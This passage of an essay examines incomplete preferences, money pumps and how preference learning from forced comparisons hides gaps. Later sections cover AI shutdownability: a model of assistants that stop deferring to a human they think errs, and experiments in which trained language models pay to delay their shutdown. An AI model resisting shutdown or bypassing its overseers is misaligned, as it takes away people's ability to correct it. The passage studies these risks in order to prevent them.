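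The policy defeats both pumps. An agent that has given up A+ for B refuses to swap B for A. In the stronger pump, an agent that has refused B at offer 3 can't take B minus a dollar at offer 4, so it keeps A. It therefore risks nothing by refusing offer 3. At offer 2, it can't accept A minus two dollars because it has already refused A minus a dollar. Looking ahead from offer 1, it sees that refusing will lead to A or B, so it has no reason to pay.

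Sami Petersen formalised this idea as a rule for choices over time, and proved that an agent with incomplete preferences that follows the rule is safe from money pumps. When the agent knows all the offers in advance and nothing is left to chance, it can avoid money pumps by listing every outcome it could reach, picking one to which it prefers no other, and sticking to the plan that leads there. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Petersen's work in support of their view that a rational agent need not maximise expected utility. Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, uses a choice between a scuba-diving holiday and a safari to argue that agents can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. He concludes that preference and rational permission are less closely connected than people usually assume.

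The drawback is that past choices now matter. Two agents with the same preferences can face the same choice between A and B, yet only one is permitted to take A, because the other once turned down A+. Gustafsson considers this the sunk-cost fallacy, since refusing A won't bring A+ back.

Sometimes the past affects what the options are worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nien-hê Hsieh's reply that constantly switching careers is a poor way to have any career, since success in one depends on sticking with it. But then the agent has an ordinary preference for staying, so there is no gap in their preferences to exploit. The policy is needed when the options themselves haven't changed.

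Taken literally, the policy is also too strict. Suppose a patient turns down A+ for B, and then a shortage makes B unavailable, leaving only A and a far worse option. The policy forbids both because both are worse than A+. An agent that compares whole plans can avoid this by deciding in advance what to do in a shortage, but it has to foresee the shortage. The agent also needs a reliable memory, because a machine that loses its records between conversations might turn down A+ on Monday and accept A on Tuesday.

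Even so, dependence on the past looks like a smaller fault than paying a dollar to avoid a choice. People who stick to a choice they made without a decisive reason don't usually seem irrational. The policy also leaves the patient's preferences incomplete. A patient who chose B over A+ may still switch back to A+ if it is on offer. The policy only bars them from settling for A.

### Would a capable agent fill its gaps?

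Thornley distinguishes the claim that rationality requires an axiom from the claim that sufficiently advanced artificial agents will satisfy it. Even if incomplete preferences are rational, capable agents might get rid of them because they can do better without them. John Wentworth makes this case in *Why Not Subagents?*

Wentworth models an agent with incomplete preferences as two people, John and David, who share a pizza and have different tastes in toppings. Either can veto a trade, so they switch toppings only when both prefer the new one. He argues that the pair would do better by agreeing in advance to give up some vetoes.

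For example, suppose one subagent scores the treatment plans with a weight of 0.4 on length, the other uses a weight of 0.6, and the patient is on plan D. Tomorrow the patient will receive a single offer, which is equally likely to be A+ or B.

| Policy | Score at weight 0.4 | Score at weight 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep both vetoes | 6 | 6 |
| Accept either offer | 6.1 | 6.15 |

If the two subagents keep their vetoes, the first blocks A+, the second blocks B, and the patient stays on D. If they agree today to accept whichever treatment is offered, both expect to gain. From then on, the agent acts as if it ranks A+ and B above D, as would an agent with a single weight of 0.48. With more such deals, the agent will fill more gaps in its preferences, and it may come to look like an ordinary maximiser of one utility function.

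This is a good argument against vetoes, which work like Bewley's inertia, but a weaker one against incomplete preferences in general. Under Sen's rule, an agent on plan D may already accept either offer, so it can adopt the better policy without changing any preference. The deal also doesn't fill the gap between A+ and B, which would take a different set of expected offers.

The gain also depends on uncertainty. If the subagents know that tomorrow's offer will be A+, the first one expects to lose and won't sign. If they think A+ has a 90 per cent chance, the first subagent expects 5.86 from accepting whichever offer comes, which is less than 6, and again refuses. The argument also relies on the agent ranking gambles by expected utility. An agent that follows Negative Dominance doesn't prefer the deal, because it doesn't prefer either possible result to D.

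Bales and colleagues question whether a finite agent could fill all the gaps in its preferences. They argue that actions have infinitely many possible outcomes, and that keeping preferences over all of them consistent might take infinite computing power. Gustafsson replies that a preference is a disposition. A calculator doesn't store the sum of every pair of numbers but can work out any sum when asked, and an agent with a utility function could likewise rank any two outcomes it is given. This seems right, and it means capable agents could have complete preferences, though it doesn't give them a reason to want this.

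Whether AI systems will have incomplete preferences probably depends on how people build them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest designing tool-like systems whose preferences are coherent within a limited task but don't fit any overall utility function. Wentworth argues that such systems face pressure to complete their preferences, which grows with the number of trades they expect and with their freedom to change their own policies. A designer who wants the preferences to stay incomplete would have to test for that pressure.

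### What each rule gives up

The rules differ less over Hare's boxes than over repeated trades, because an agent that ranks gambles by expected utility will choose the box with the added dollar under any of them.

| Rule | May choose D from the full menu | May swap A+ for B, then B for A | Ignores past choices and current holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any maximal option (Sen) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
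| Best on some admissible function (Levi) | No | Yes | Yes |
| Inertia (Bewley) | Only if D is the default | No | No |
| Random among maximal options | Yes | Yes, one time in four | Yes |
| Maximal, but nothing worse than an option turned down (Thornley) | Yes | No | No |
| One fixed weight | No | No | Yes |

The one-in-four figure assumes the agent decides each swap by flipping a fair coin. Like the rest of that column, it also assumes the agent considers each offer separately.

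Suppose an agent's preferences do not rank B against either A or A+, an improved version of A. If the agent may take B over A+ and A over B, whatever happened before, it may do both in turn and end up with A when it could have kept A+. To prevent this loss, it has to consider what it previously refused, favour what it already has, or anticipate the second offer and take it into account. Giving the values fixed weights avoids the loss without any of this, but only by making the preferences complete.

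For a single choice, Sen's rule is enough, and it requires the least of the agent. For a series of choices, Thornley's policy is the best of these rules if the agent can remember its past choices and plan ahead. Inertia is safer for an agent that lacks these abilities, if someone has chosen the starting point carefully.

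## Learning values from forced comparisons

The rules for choosing with incomplete preferences assume that the gaps in the ranking are already known. A system that learns from people's choices has to find those gaps itself. The usual method makes this hard because it forces people to pick one of two options, then fits a single score to each option to account for all their picks.

### From choices to scores

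Developers commonly train chatbots using people's comparisons of responses. As Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues explain in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025), annotators compare two responses to a prompt and say which is better. A separate program, the reward model, learns to give higher scores to the responses that annotators chose. Developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score highly, while keeping it close to an earlier version of itself.

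The usual link between scores and choices is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x) is the score of option x, the chance that someone picks x over y is

P(x over y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))).

Two options with equal scores have an even chance of being chosen. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73 per cent, and a lead of two points raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible. The model therefore allows for inconsistent answers, but only by treating the options' scores as close.

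A preferential gap can produce inconsistent answers too. Suppose 100 people who share the patient's values compare each pair of plans. Ninety choose A+ over A. None of the 100 has a preference between B and either version of A, but they must answer, so they split evenly.

| Comparison | People's choices | Best Bradley–Terry fit |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |
| A over B | 50% | 36% |

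No set of scores fits all three rows. The even splits imply that A and A+ have the same score as B, but the first row implies that A+ is 2.2 points above A. The best compromise puts A+ about 0.58 points above B and A about 0.58 points below B. More answers in the same proportions would not change these scores.

The misfit is easy to overlook because the model predicts each plan's total wins exactly (140 for A+, 100 for B and 60 for A). A developer could notice the error with many answers about the same pair, but would find it much harder with only one answer per pair. A machine that maximises the learned score will always choose A+ over B, although nobody preferred it to B.

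A developer who notices the even split still can't tell what caused it. As Wang points out, a recorded choice looks the same whether the person preferred the option, picked it arbitrarily or formed a preference by thinking it over.

### When the principles disagree

Buyl and colleagues tried to measure how much annotators have to decide for themselves. They took 21 principles for chatbots from an earlier project that consulted the public, and asked the language model GPT-4o which of two responses each principle favoured. The pairs of responses came from two datasets that developers use to train chatbots to be safe, one from Anthropic and one called PKU.

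If at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other, there is consensus. If two principles favour different responses, there is conflict, and if no principle favours either, there is indifference. The principles conflicted on between 15 and 20 per cent of the pairs. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot responds to someone with worrying symptoms, and the principles are to be accurate, to refer people to experts and to reduce anxiety. An annotator who puts accuracy first will choose a different response from one who most wants to calm the patient, and the dataset doesn't record either annotator's reasons.

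We can't tell from these figures how many answers conceal a preferential gap. As Wang notes, a conflict of principles is not the same as incomparability, so a conflict shows only where a gap could be.

Annotators also went against a consensus in 28.9 per cent of such cases in the Anthropic data and 14.4 per cent in the PKU data. Buyl and colleagues call this arbitrary discretion, while *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) suggests that it often comes from misreading or ignoring the principles. Alternatively, GPT-4o may have misjudged what a principle favoured, or the annotators may have cared about something that wasn't on the list.

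Buyl and colleagues summarise how annotators settle conflicts between principles by counting how often each principle wins against each of the others, then using a formula like Bradley and Terry's to give each principle one number. This makes the annotators' priorities easier to inspect, but if annotators have no settled view about which of two principles should win, the number doesn't show it.

### A rational person who seems to make mistakes

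Forced answers may also affect whether a machine lets people overrule it. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Alessio Benavoli, Alessandro Facchini and Marco Zaffalon study a game between a person and an assistant. The assistant's only aim is to maximise the person's utility, which it must learn from the person's choices. It has found an action that might improve on the current situation. It can take the action, do nothing, or defer by proposing the action and letting the person allow it or switch the assistant off.

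In the first version of the game, the person has a single utility function but may make random errors. An assistant that is unsure what the person wants gains by deferring if the person never errs, because the person knows more than it does. But if the assistant already knows exactly what the person wants, it can only lose by deferring to someone who sometimes picks the worse option.

The person in the second version has two utility functions and makes no errors. If the options are incomparable and the person must choose, they combine the two functions with a weight that varies a little between occasions. For example, suppose the patient's weight on length of life averages 0.5 and typically varies by 0.05. The patient then always chooses A+ over A. A+ has the same average lead over B, but the patient chooses it over B only when the weight is above 0.47, which happens about 72 per cent of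 the time.

Benavoli and colleagues prove that the forced choices of a person with two utility functions look almost exactly like those of a person with one utility function who makes random errors. The apparent errors are larger when the two utilities conflict. An assistant that is certain of its estimate will therefore never defer to the person with two utilities, even though that person has done nothing irrational.

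The remedy is to let the person say that two options are incomparable, and to give the assistant a list of utilities instead of a single utility. An action then counts as dominated only if another action is better according to every utility on the list.

| Person | Assistant | Deferring, with one utility | Deferring, with several utilities and gaps allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | Certain | As good as the best alternative | Never dominated |
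| Makes no errors | Uncertain | Always best | Never dominated |
| Makes errors | Certain | Never best | Always dominated |
| Makes errors | Uncertain | Depends on the case | Depends on the case |

If preferences can have gaps, a rational person no longer looks error-prone, so the assistant loses its reason to bypass that person. However, the theorem shows only that deferring to the person is never dominated, which is weaker than showing that it is always best. Taking the action immediately may be undominated too, and the theorem doesn't determine which option the assistant chooses.

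The proof also assumes that the person's weight varies. A patient who settled every forced choice with a weight of exactly 0.5 would seem perfectly consistent. The assistant would have no reason to distrust the patient and would learn a complete ranking that the patient doesn't have.

### Why a tie button is not enough

The simplest change is to let people call a comparison a tie. In 1970, Roger Davidson extended the Bradley–Terry model to allow ties. In his version, ties are most likely when two options have equal scores and become less likely as the scores move apart.

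Suppose half the people now call a tie in the two hard comparisons, and nobody calls a tie in the easy one. The other half still split evenly in the hard comparisons.

| Comparison | First wins, tie, second wins | Best fit with ties |
|---|---|---|
| A+ and A | 90%, 0%, 10% | 61%, 29%, 9% |
| A+ and B | 25%, 50%, 25% | 46%, 35%, 18% |
| B and A | 25%, 50%, 25% | 46%, 35%, 18% |

The model now predicts many ties between A+ and A, where there were none, and still ranks A+ above B. It treats a tie as a sign that two scores are close, and the scores of A and A+ can't both be close to B's while being far from each other.

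A different rule for ties might fit these three plans better, but it would fail with a fourth plan, B+, which is B with slightly more independence. Comparing A+ with A or B+ with B is easy, but comparing A+ with B or B+ with A is hard. A+'s lead over A plus B+'s lead over B always equals A+'s lead over B plus B+'s lead over A, so the two easy leads can't both be larger than both hard ones. If ties always become rarer as scores move apart, then no scores can make ties more common in both hard comparisons than in both easy ones.

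Evidence also suggests that people use such a button even when they don't consider the options equal. In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two patients should get a kidney. One group of 60 had to choose a patient in all 15 questions, while another group of 62 could also ask for a coin toss. The second group chose the coin toss in 30 per cent of their answers.

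In the group that had to choose, the more popular patient got 83 per cent of the votes. In the group that could ask for a coin toss, that patient got 89 per cent if we ignore the tosses, and 77 per cent if we count each toss as half a vote for each patient. Neither figure matches the forced choices, so a learner can't safely discard indecision or treat it as an even split. But people can ask for a coin toss for several reasons, including not wanting to be responsible for the decision.

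### One person with several priorities

*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why someone might not choose. Its model gives one person several priorities, each with its own ranking and a weight. The model totals the evidence for each option separately rather than immediately subtracting one from the other. If both totals are small, the person is indifferent, as when a runaway trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich. If both are large and nearly equal, the person is in conflict, as when the trolley will hit either their mother or 1,000 strangers.

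With equal weights and scores rescaled from 0 to 1, the evidence is 0.225 for A+ over B and 0.2 for B over A+. The difference is 6 per cent of the total, so the patient is in conflict if the conflict threshold is 25 per cent. Between A+ and A, the evidence is 0.025 for A+ and 0 for A. There is no conflict, but the patient prefers A+ only if the indifference threshold is low enough. At the 0.25 threshold in Flanigan and Si's first experiment, the model would classify the patient as indifferent.

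In the simulations, a decision rule picks one of five candidates, for example to receive a kidney. Each candidate has five features, and the simulated person has one priority for each feature. The learner estimates the weights of these priorities from comparisons between two candidates. At each step, it selects the question predicted to be most informative from 50 possible questions. Flanigan and Si repeated this for 40 randomly drawn sets of weights.

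In the first experiment, the person must always choose, and the learner assumes the Bradley–Terry model. When undecided, the person chooses in one of three ways that this model doesn't account for. The table gives the resulting loss as a share of the difference between the best and worst candidates, first on average and then for the worst decision the learned rule could make.

| What the person does when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
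|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the most important priority that favours one side | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The learned weights were off by 14 to 24 per cent of the largest possible error. Forced answers therefore did little harm in typical decisions, where the best candidate usually still ranked first despite the wrong weights, but they did much more harm in the worst cases.

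In the second experiment, the person could report indecision, and the learner took those reports into account. With both thresholds at 0.4, the learner needed about 25 questions to bring the total error in the weights below 0.05, out of a maximum of 2. A learner that got only forced answers still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions, even though these answers followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. A learner that discarded the undecided answers did worst, with an error of 0.34 after 100 questions.

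The treatment plans show that an undecided answer is informative because it limits the weight on length of life from both sides. Suppose the patient answers without random error and reports conflict between A+ and B. With the conflict threshold at 25 per cent, the weight must then be between about 0.35 and 0.60. If the patient had to choose and picked A+, that choice would show only that the weight was above 0.47.

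These are simulations, and Flanigan and Si acknowledge that real people might report indecision to avoid the effort of deciding. They also note that the benefit may be smaller when the learner can't pick its questions. When the simulated person was undecided about most comparisons, forced answers worked better. The experiments measure success by how well the learner finds one set of weights. The results give a good reason to record indecision, even for a designer who wants a single score in the end, but they don't test whether the person's ranking has gaps.

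Comparing candidates two at a time also misses priorities about a whole series of decisions. Someone who wants two patients to get one treatment each can't say who should get the first until they know who gets the second. Flanigan and Si prove that forced comparisons can't reveal such a priority, however many the person answers. In one example, a person cares mainly about equality and slightly about their own family. The learner detects only the concern for family and produces a rule that gives the family everything. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities before asking them to compare cases.

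### A label for incomparable options

*On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) includes incomparability in its model. An expert compares two records of an agent's behaviour and gives one of four answers: the first is better, the second is better, they are equivalent, or they are incomparable. The learner then looks for several rewards, one for each objective, and the designer has to specify the number of objectives.

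Each answer gets a score, and a higher score makes the answer more probable. The score for "the first is better" is half the sum of its leads on all the objectives, and the score for "the second is better" is the same number with the opposite sign. "Equivalent" has a constant score, α. With d objectives, the score for "incomparable" is

γ√d × (standard deviation of the leads) + β.

The standard deviation measures how much the leads differ, and γ sets how sensitive the expert is to conflict. With one objective and no "incomparable" answer, the model reduces to Davidson's.

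A+ is 4.5 higher than B on length of life and 4 lower on independence. It is 0.5 higher than A on length of life and equal to it on independence. The answer "the first is better" scores 0.25 in both comparisons. But if γ is 0.5 and β is 0, "incomparable" scores about 3.0 for A+ and B and only 0.18 for A+ and A. With α at 0.1, the model gives "incomparable" a probability of 86 per cent for A+ and B. For A+ and A, the most likely answer is that A+ is better, but its probability is only 29 per cent because the improvement is so small.

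Drago and colleagues also set conditions for any reasonable model of these answers. If one option is far ahead on everything, the most likely answer should be that it is better. The most likely answer should be "equivalent" if the options are level on everything, and "incomparable" if each is far ahead on something. They prove that with two or more objectives, no model that meets these conditions can have a convex loss. The loss measures how badly the model fits the answers. A convex loss is shaped like a bowl, so a program that keeps moving downhill will reach the lowest point.

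To see why, suppose one objective gains exactly what another loses along an infinite line. "Incomparable" must be the most likely answer far out in both directions, so its loss has to stay low in both directions. A convex curve that does this must be flat, so "incomparable" would be just as likely in the middle, where the options are identical, as it is far out. But "equivalent" has to be the most likely answer in the middle, which is impossible unless the loss for some other answer is not convex.

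In practice, training may therefore stop at a solution that isn't the best one. Drago and colleagues prove a guarantee for such solutions, but it includes an error term that grows with the share of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. They give a method that finds the best solution for two objectives, but the problem is still open for three.

Even a perfect fit doesn't fully identify the objectives, because the model's predictions depend only on the sum of the leads and how spread out they are. Suppose there are three objectives. In one comparison, an option leads by 3 on the first and is level on the others. In another, an option trails by 1 on the first and leads by 2 on each of the others. The objectives conflict only in the second comparison, but the model makes the same predictions for both because the leads have the same sum and spread.

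The learner can always recover the sum of the objectives, and so the behaviour that is best when all of them count equally. With two objectives, it can also recover each one, but not which is which or how strongly they conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives fit the answers equally well. As a result, the policies it finds for unequal weights are only approximately undominated with three objectives, and with more than three the guarantees are so weak that they rule out almost nothing.

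### Can people tell the difference?

Wang doubts that better labels would help much. An "incomparable" button is useful only if the people who press it can distinguish incomparability from both indifference and uncertainty. Wang thinks this takes careful conceptual work that ordinary respondents can't be expected to do. A small group of trained experts might manage it, but they wouldn't represent everyone else.

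Flanigan and Si cite evidence that people feel undecided and can say so. They examined interviews from *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), in which Vijay Keswani and colleagues had 20 people talk through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed signs of indecision at least once, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was difficult, and eight did so in at least two choices. One participant, who had to choose between 10 more years for a patient with a dependent and 20 more years for a patient without one, said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

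Many participants in the interviews also said they weighed the patients' features against each other, but they could give only relative weights, not exact ones. We would expect this if a range of weights is reasonable, but also if each person has an exact weight and can't state it.

The evidence resolves only part of Wang's doubt. The interviews and coin tosses show that people can report being undecided, but they don't show that people can report why they are undecided. People may hesitate or feel uncomfortable because they are unsure of the facts, or because they think about the fact that someone will die whichever patient gets the kidney.

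The distinction between conflict and indifference may not matter for learning weights. In Flanigan and Si's simulations, a single button for all kinds of indecision worked almost as well as separate buttons for the two. A designer who wants to know where the ranking has gaps needs the distinction, but respondents don't have to draw it themselves. The designer can instead use small improvements, as Messerli and Reuter did with careers, and ask respondents to compare A with B, A+ (a slightly improved A) with A, and A+ with B.

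This takes three questions instead of one, and it still doesn't rule out that the patient is uncertain. The designer could explain the plans in more detail and ask again. If the patient then chooses, the indecision was probably due to missing information. If the patient is still undecided, the designer can't tell why from the answers alone.

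## Preference gaps in trained models

Researchers can give an AI model the same comparison hundreds of times, which would tire a patient, and the model has no access to its earlier answers unless the researchers include them. This lets them check whether a model trained on a single number ends up ranking every pair of options.

### What an even split can mean

Researchers usually infer a model's preferences from its behaviour. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) say that an agent prefers X to Y if and only if it would always choose X over Y. If it would sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, it lacks a preference between them. (Wang doubts that models really choose, but this definition covers only what they do.)

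By this definition, a model that picks A half the time and B half the time lacks a preference, but the split could have several causes. The model may be indifferent, have a preferential gap, or be unsure which option is better. The split may also come from how the question is written, since some models pick whichever option comes first when they have little else to go on. Averaged over both orders, such a model's answers split evenly, even though its answer to each version of the question never varies.

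Small improvements to an option, which decision theorists call sweetenings, can help distinguish indifference from a preference gap in models as well as in people. Thornley and colleagues assume that an indifferent agent responds to every sweetening, while an agent with a gap ignores some of them. Suppose a model splits evenly between treatment plans A and B, and picks A+, a slightly improved version of A, over A 90 per cent of the time. If it still splits evenly between A+ and B, this assumption suggests that it has a gap between A and B.

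| Comparison | If the model is indifferent between A and B | If it has a gap |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 50% | 50% |
| A+ over A | 90% | 90% |
| A+ over B | 90% | About 50% |

The middle column follows from the Bradley–Terry formula, because if A and B have equal scores, A+ has the same lead over both. The second row is a necessary check. If the model doesn't distinguish A+ from A, a persistent split between A+ and B doesn't rule out equal scores for A and B.

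As with people, the test doesn't distinguish a preference gap from ignorance. It also doesn't rule out that the model forms a new complete ranking for every answer. For example, if such a model's weight on length of life averages 0.5 and typically varies by 0.2, it chooses A+ over A almost every time, but A+ over B only 56 per cent of the time.

### Are larger models more complete?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to compare pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, which ranged from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers put the options in both orders and usually asked each question ten times. They then gave each outcome an average utility and a spread, chosen to fit the answers.

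Larger models were more decisive, meaning they picked the same option more reliably, and their preferences had fewer cycles. For the largest models, the chance of a cycle among three outcomes was below 1 per cent. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices better.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret greater decisiveness as a form of emerging completeness, but a model can have either one without the other. A model that was indifferent between all 500 outcomes would have complete preferences and the lowest possible decisiveness. A model with many gaps could look fully decisive if it settled each one by a fixed habit, such as picking whichever outcome involves more money. The only permitted answers were "A" and "B", so no answer could indicate a gap.

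The low rate of cycles is better evidence. If a model picks either outcome with equal probability whenever it has a gap, three outcomes related like A, A+ and B form a cycle a quarter of the time, when the model picks A over B and B over A+. With cycles below 1 per cent, fewer than 4 per cent of the sampled triples can be of this kind, so the largest models rarely seem to settle gaps at random on this list. But the list is so varied that few triples would contain both an outcome and a slightly better version of it, and gaps are easiest to find in triples that do.

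When they had no clear favourite, some large models also picked by position. GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whichever order the options were in. Mazeika and colleagues argue that this is how models express indifference when they have to choose, because utilities fit the data better if such answers count as an even split. But a preference gap would also count as an even split, so the better fit doesn't favour indifference over a gap.

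One example from Mazeika and colleagues comes close to a sweetening test. When GPT-4o was offered $3,000 or a car, it answered "A" whichever option was listed first. It always took the money when the sum was $10,000 and always took the car when the sum was $1,000. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that it was indifferent at $3,000, but the sums are too far apart to show this. A model with a preference gap between the car and every sum from $2,000 to $5,000 would have given the same answers. If GPT-4o was indifferent at $3,000 and prefers $3,100 to $3,000, it should take $3,100 over the car, but its answers for these three sums don't show whether it would.

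### Five versions of the same dilemma

A model may also answer a question the same way each time, but answer differently when the story around it changes. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, collected 366,120 forced choices from eight models. Some questions set two values against each other, such as security and universalism (concern for all people and for nature). Others were about which kind of evidence or which source to trust. Each question specified a field, such as medicine or defence, how serious the situation was, and how soon someone had to decide. The model then wrote a matching dilemma and chose a side. It did this five times for each set of conditions, with a new story each time.

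Lee measured consistency on the questions about values in four of the seven fields. Depending on the model, all five answers agreed in 57.4 to 69.2 per cent of cases. When Lee repeated identical prompts three to four weeks later, the models gave the same answer 91.7 to 98.6 per cent of the time. Lee concludes that most of the instability comes from the way the story frames the choice, and little from random noise. (Lee also reports that at least three of the five answers always agreed, but with only two possible answers this is bound to happen.)

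Very different patterns of choice could produce these scores. A model could pick its favoured value about 90 to 93 per cent of the time in every dilemma, or it could choose at random with even odds in 33 to 45 per cent of dilemmas and choose consistently in the rest. Lee found that agreement was lowest for pairs such as security and universalism, which every model ranked in its top three, and nearly complete for hedonism and universalism. So the inconsistency seems to be concentrated in the harder conflicts. We'd expect that if the models had preference gaps there, but also if they ranked those values nearly equal.

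A model may change its answer without lacking a preference. It wrote five different stories, so the facts may have favoured security in one and universalism in another, and an agent with complete preferences would then switch too. To measure sensitivity to wording alone, researchers would have to keep the facts fixed and rephrase them. The steady answers to identical prompts don't rule out gaps either. Lee set the models' temperature, which controls how random their output is, to zero, so a model with a gap would probably still give the same answer each time.

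### A reward that falls with repetition

Researchers can also try to create preference gaps through training. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents that have no preference about when people shut them down, so that they have no reason to resist. To be useful, these agents should still have preferences between outcomes with the same shutdown time.

Thornley and colleagues first tried this with simple agents that collect coins on a small grid. In their main example, a run lasts four steps unless the agent moves onto a button that adds four more. The best coin it can collect is worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long one. If the reward is just the value of the coin, the agent learns to press the button every time.

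The new reward groups many runs on the same grid into a series and pays less for a run length that the agent has already chosen often. In run i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

N is the number of times the agent has already chosen this length in the series, and k is the number of lengths available. The most the agent could collect in a run of this length is m, so the best short run and the best long run both start out worth 1. λ is a constant between 0 and 1, and the experiments used 0.9.

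When the agent can choose between two lengths, the factor is 1 in the first run. In the second run, it is 0.95 if the agent repeats its choice and 1.05 if it switches. After ten runs of the same length, the factor is 0.59 for repeating that length and 1.69 for switching.

The agent can't see or remember which lengths it chose before, so it can't alternate. The best it can do is choose a length at random, with equal chances, and then collect as much as possible within that length. Over two runs this earns 2.001 on average, compared with 1.949 for always choosing the same length. Thornley and colleagues prove that for any series of more than one run, every policy that maximises expected reward does both.

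The experiment used two measures, neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length. With two lengths, it is 0 if the agent always chooses the same one and 1 if it chooses each half the time. Usefulness is the share of the available coins the agent collects, given the length it chose. After 131,072 runs, agents with the ordinary reward pressed the button nearly every time. Agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time, taking the 3 when they pressed it and the 2 when they didn't. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the ordinary agents.

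In a complicated task, the value of m may be unknown, so Thornley and colleagues trained other agents without dividing by it. They used a grid where one coin was worth 1 and the other's value ranged from 0.01 to 100. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 as long as the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. An agent with a neutrality of 0.5 still chooses its rarer length about 11 per cent of the time.

### Neural networks and language models

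The first agents were trained on only one grid. In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on 976 grids and tested them on 200 with new designs. On the new grids, agents trained with two learning algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while agents trained on the ordinary reward scored 0. Usefulness was 0.74 with both algorithms, compared with 0.67 and 0.64 for agents trained on the ordinary reward. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

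They also trained a language model, but the order of the options partly explained the result. An October 2026 update of *Towards shutdownable agents* replaces that experiment with ones on four larger models that randomize the order. In a typical prompt, the model can be shut down after 50,000 steps and deliver an analysis that scores 5 or 3, or be shut down after 100,000 steps and deliver one that scores 9 or 7. The new reward trains the model to choose randomly between the 5 and the 9.

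| Model | Neutrality, ordinary reward | Neutrality, new reward | Pays to delay shutdown, ordinary reward | Pays to delay shutdown, new reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 87% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.02 | 0.76 | 98% | 93% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 0.06 | 0.65 | 86% | 66% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.04 | 0.88 | 94% | 75% |

The neutrality figures come from eight answers to each prompt, a sample so small that a fair coin would score only about 0.90 on average. Usefulness was at least 0.99 for all four models. Nearly all of the randomness remained among answers to prompts that listed the options in the same order.

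The last two columns come from a harder test with gambles. In one prompt, the model has a 65 per cent chance of early shutdown, when its work would score 3, and a 35 per cent chance of late shutdown, when it would score 9. It can spend effort to cut the chance of early shutdown to 25 per cent, but its work would then score only 1 at early shutdown or 7 at late shutdown. The researchers want the model to decline this option, which lowers the score at each shutdown time but raises the expected score from 5.1 to 5.5.

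### Is the coin toss a gap?

Thornley and colleagues argue, by the same reasoning as the small-improvement argument, that their agents' random choices can't all reflect indifference. If an agent prefers one long run to another, but chooses randomly between each of them and some short run, at least one of those random choices must reflect a preference gap.

One of their grids shows part of this pattern. When both runs were long, agents consistently took a coin worth 2 over a coin worth 1. They chose randomly between a long run with the coin worth 2 and a short run with a coin worth 1. The full test also needs a choice between a short run and a long run that each have a coin worth 1, on a grid without the coin worth 2.

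A sceptic could reply that the agent has a complete ranking, based on the share of the available coins that each run collects, but this works only if the description of each outcome includes what else was available. On the grid with the 2, the best long run and the best short run both score 1, so the agent is indifferent between them, and the long run with the 1 scores a half. Without the 2, the long run with the 1 becomes the best long run and scores 1, so an agent that follows the training reward would choose randomly between it and the best short run. No fixed utility for "a long run with a coin worth 1" fits the agent's behaviour on both grids. Including the alternatives in each outcome's description solves this, but the same method lets a scalar fit nearly any pattern of choice.

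The experiments on language models are close to a sweetening test because the available scores differ from prompt to prompt. If a model ranked all the outcomes on one scale, it should stop splitting its choices when the later shutdown comes with a much better score. The average neutrality of gpt-oss-20b was 0.88, close to a fair coin's 0.90, so the model can't have stopped splitting its choices often.

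The results with gambles are less convincing. All four models still paid to delay shutdown in most of their answers on the main test, as if scores at the two shutdown times were on one scale. When the gain in expected score was small, the rate for Qwen3-14B fell to 45 per cent, compared with 71 per cent under the ordinary reward. General randomness would only have pulled it towards 50 per cent, so the training did more than add noise. A model that pays might still have gaps, because Thornley derives the refusal to pay from gaps together with other conditions, and the model may violate one of those instead. (Random choice can also leave an agent open to the simple money pump.)

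For choices without risk, a scalar training signal need not produce an agent with complete preferences. The reward ranks every series of runs, but an agent can earn the highest reward by leaving short and long runs unranked against each other. Under the ordinary reward, the same kinds of agent and model nearly always settled on one length, so such gaps seem to need deliberate training. The designers also had to choose in advance which outcomes to leave unranked. This was easy because the length of a run can be observed directly, but it would be much harder for treatment plans.

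## What a machine should do when options are on a par

A university department is hiring a lecturer and uses a program to rank the applicants. Maya scores 8 out of 10 for research and 4 for teaching, while Tom scores 4 for research and 8 for teaching. The department cares about both, and any weight on research from 0.4 to 0.6 seems reasonable. As with treatment plans A and B, which have the same scores, Maya comes out ahead at some weights and Tom at others. If Maya wins a minor research prize, her research score rises to 8.5, like plan A+, but the choice is still hard.

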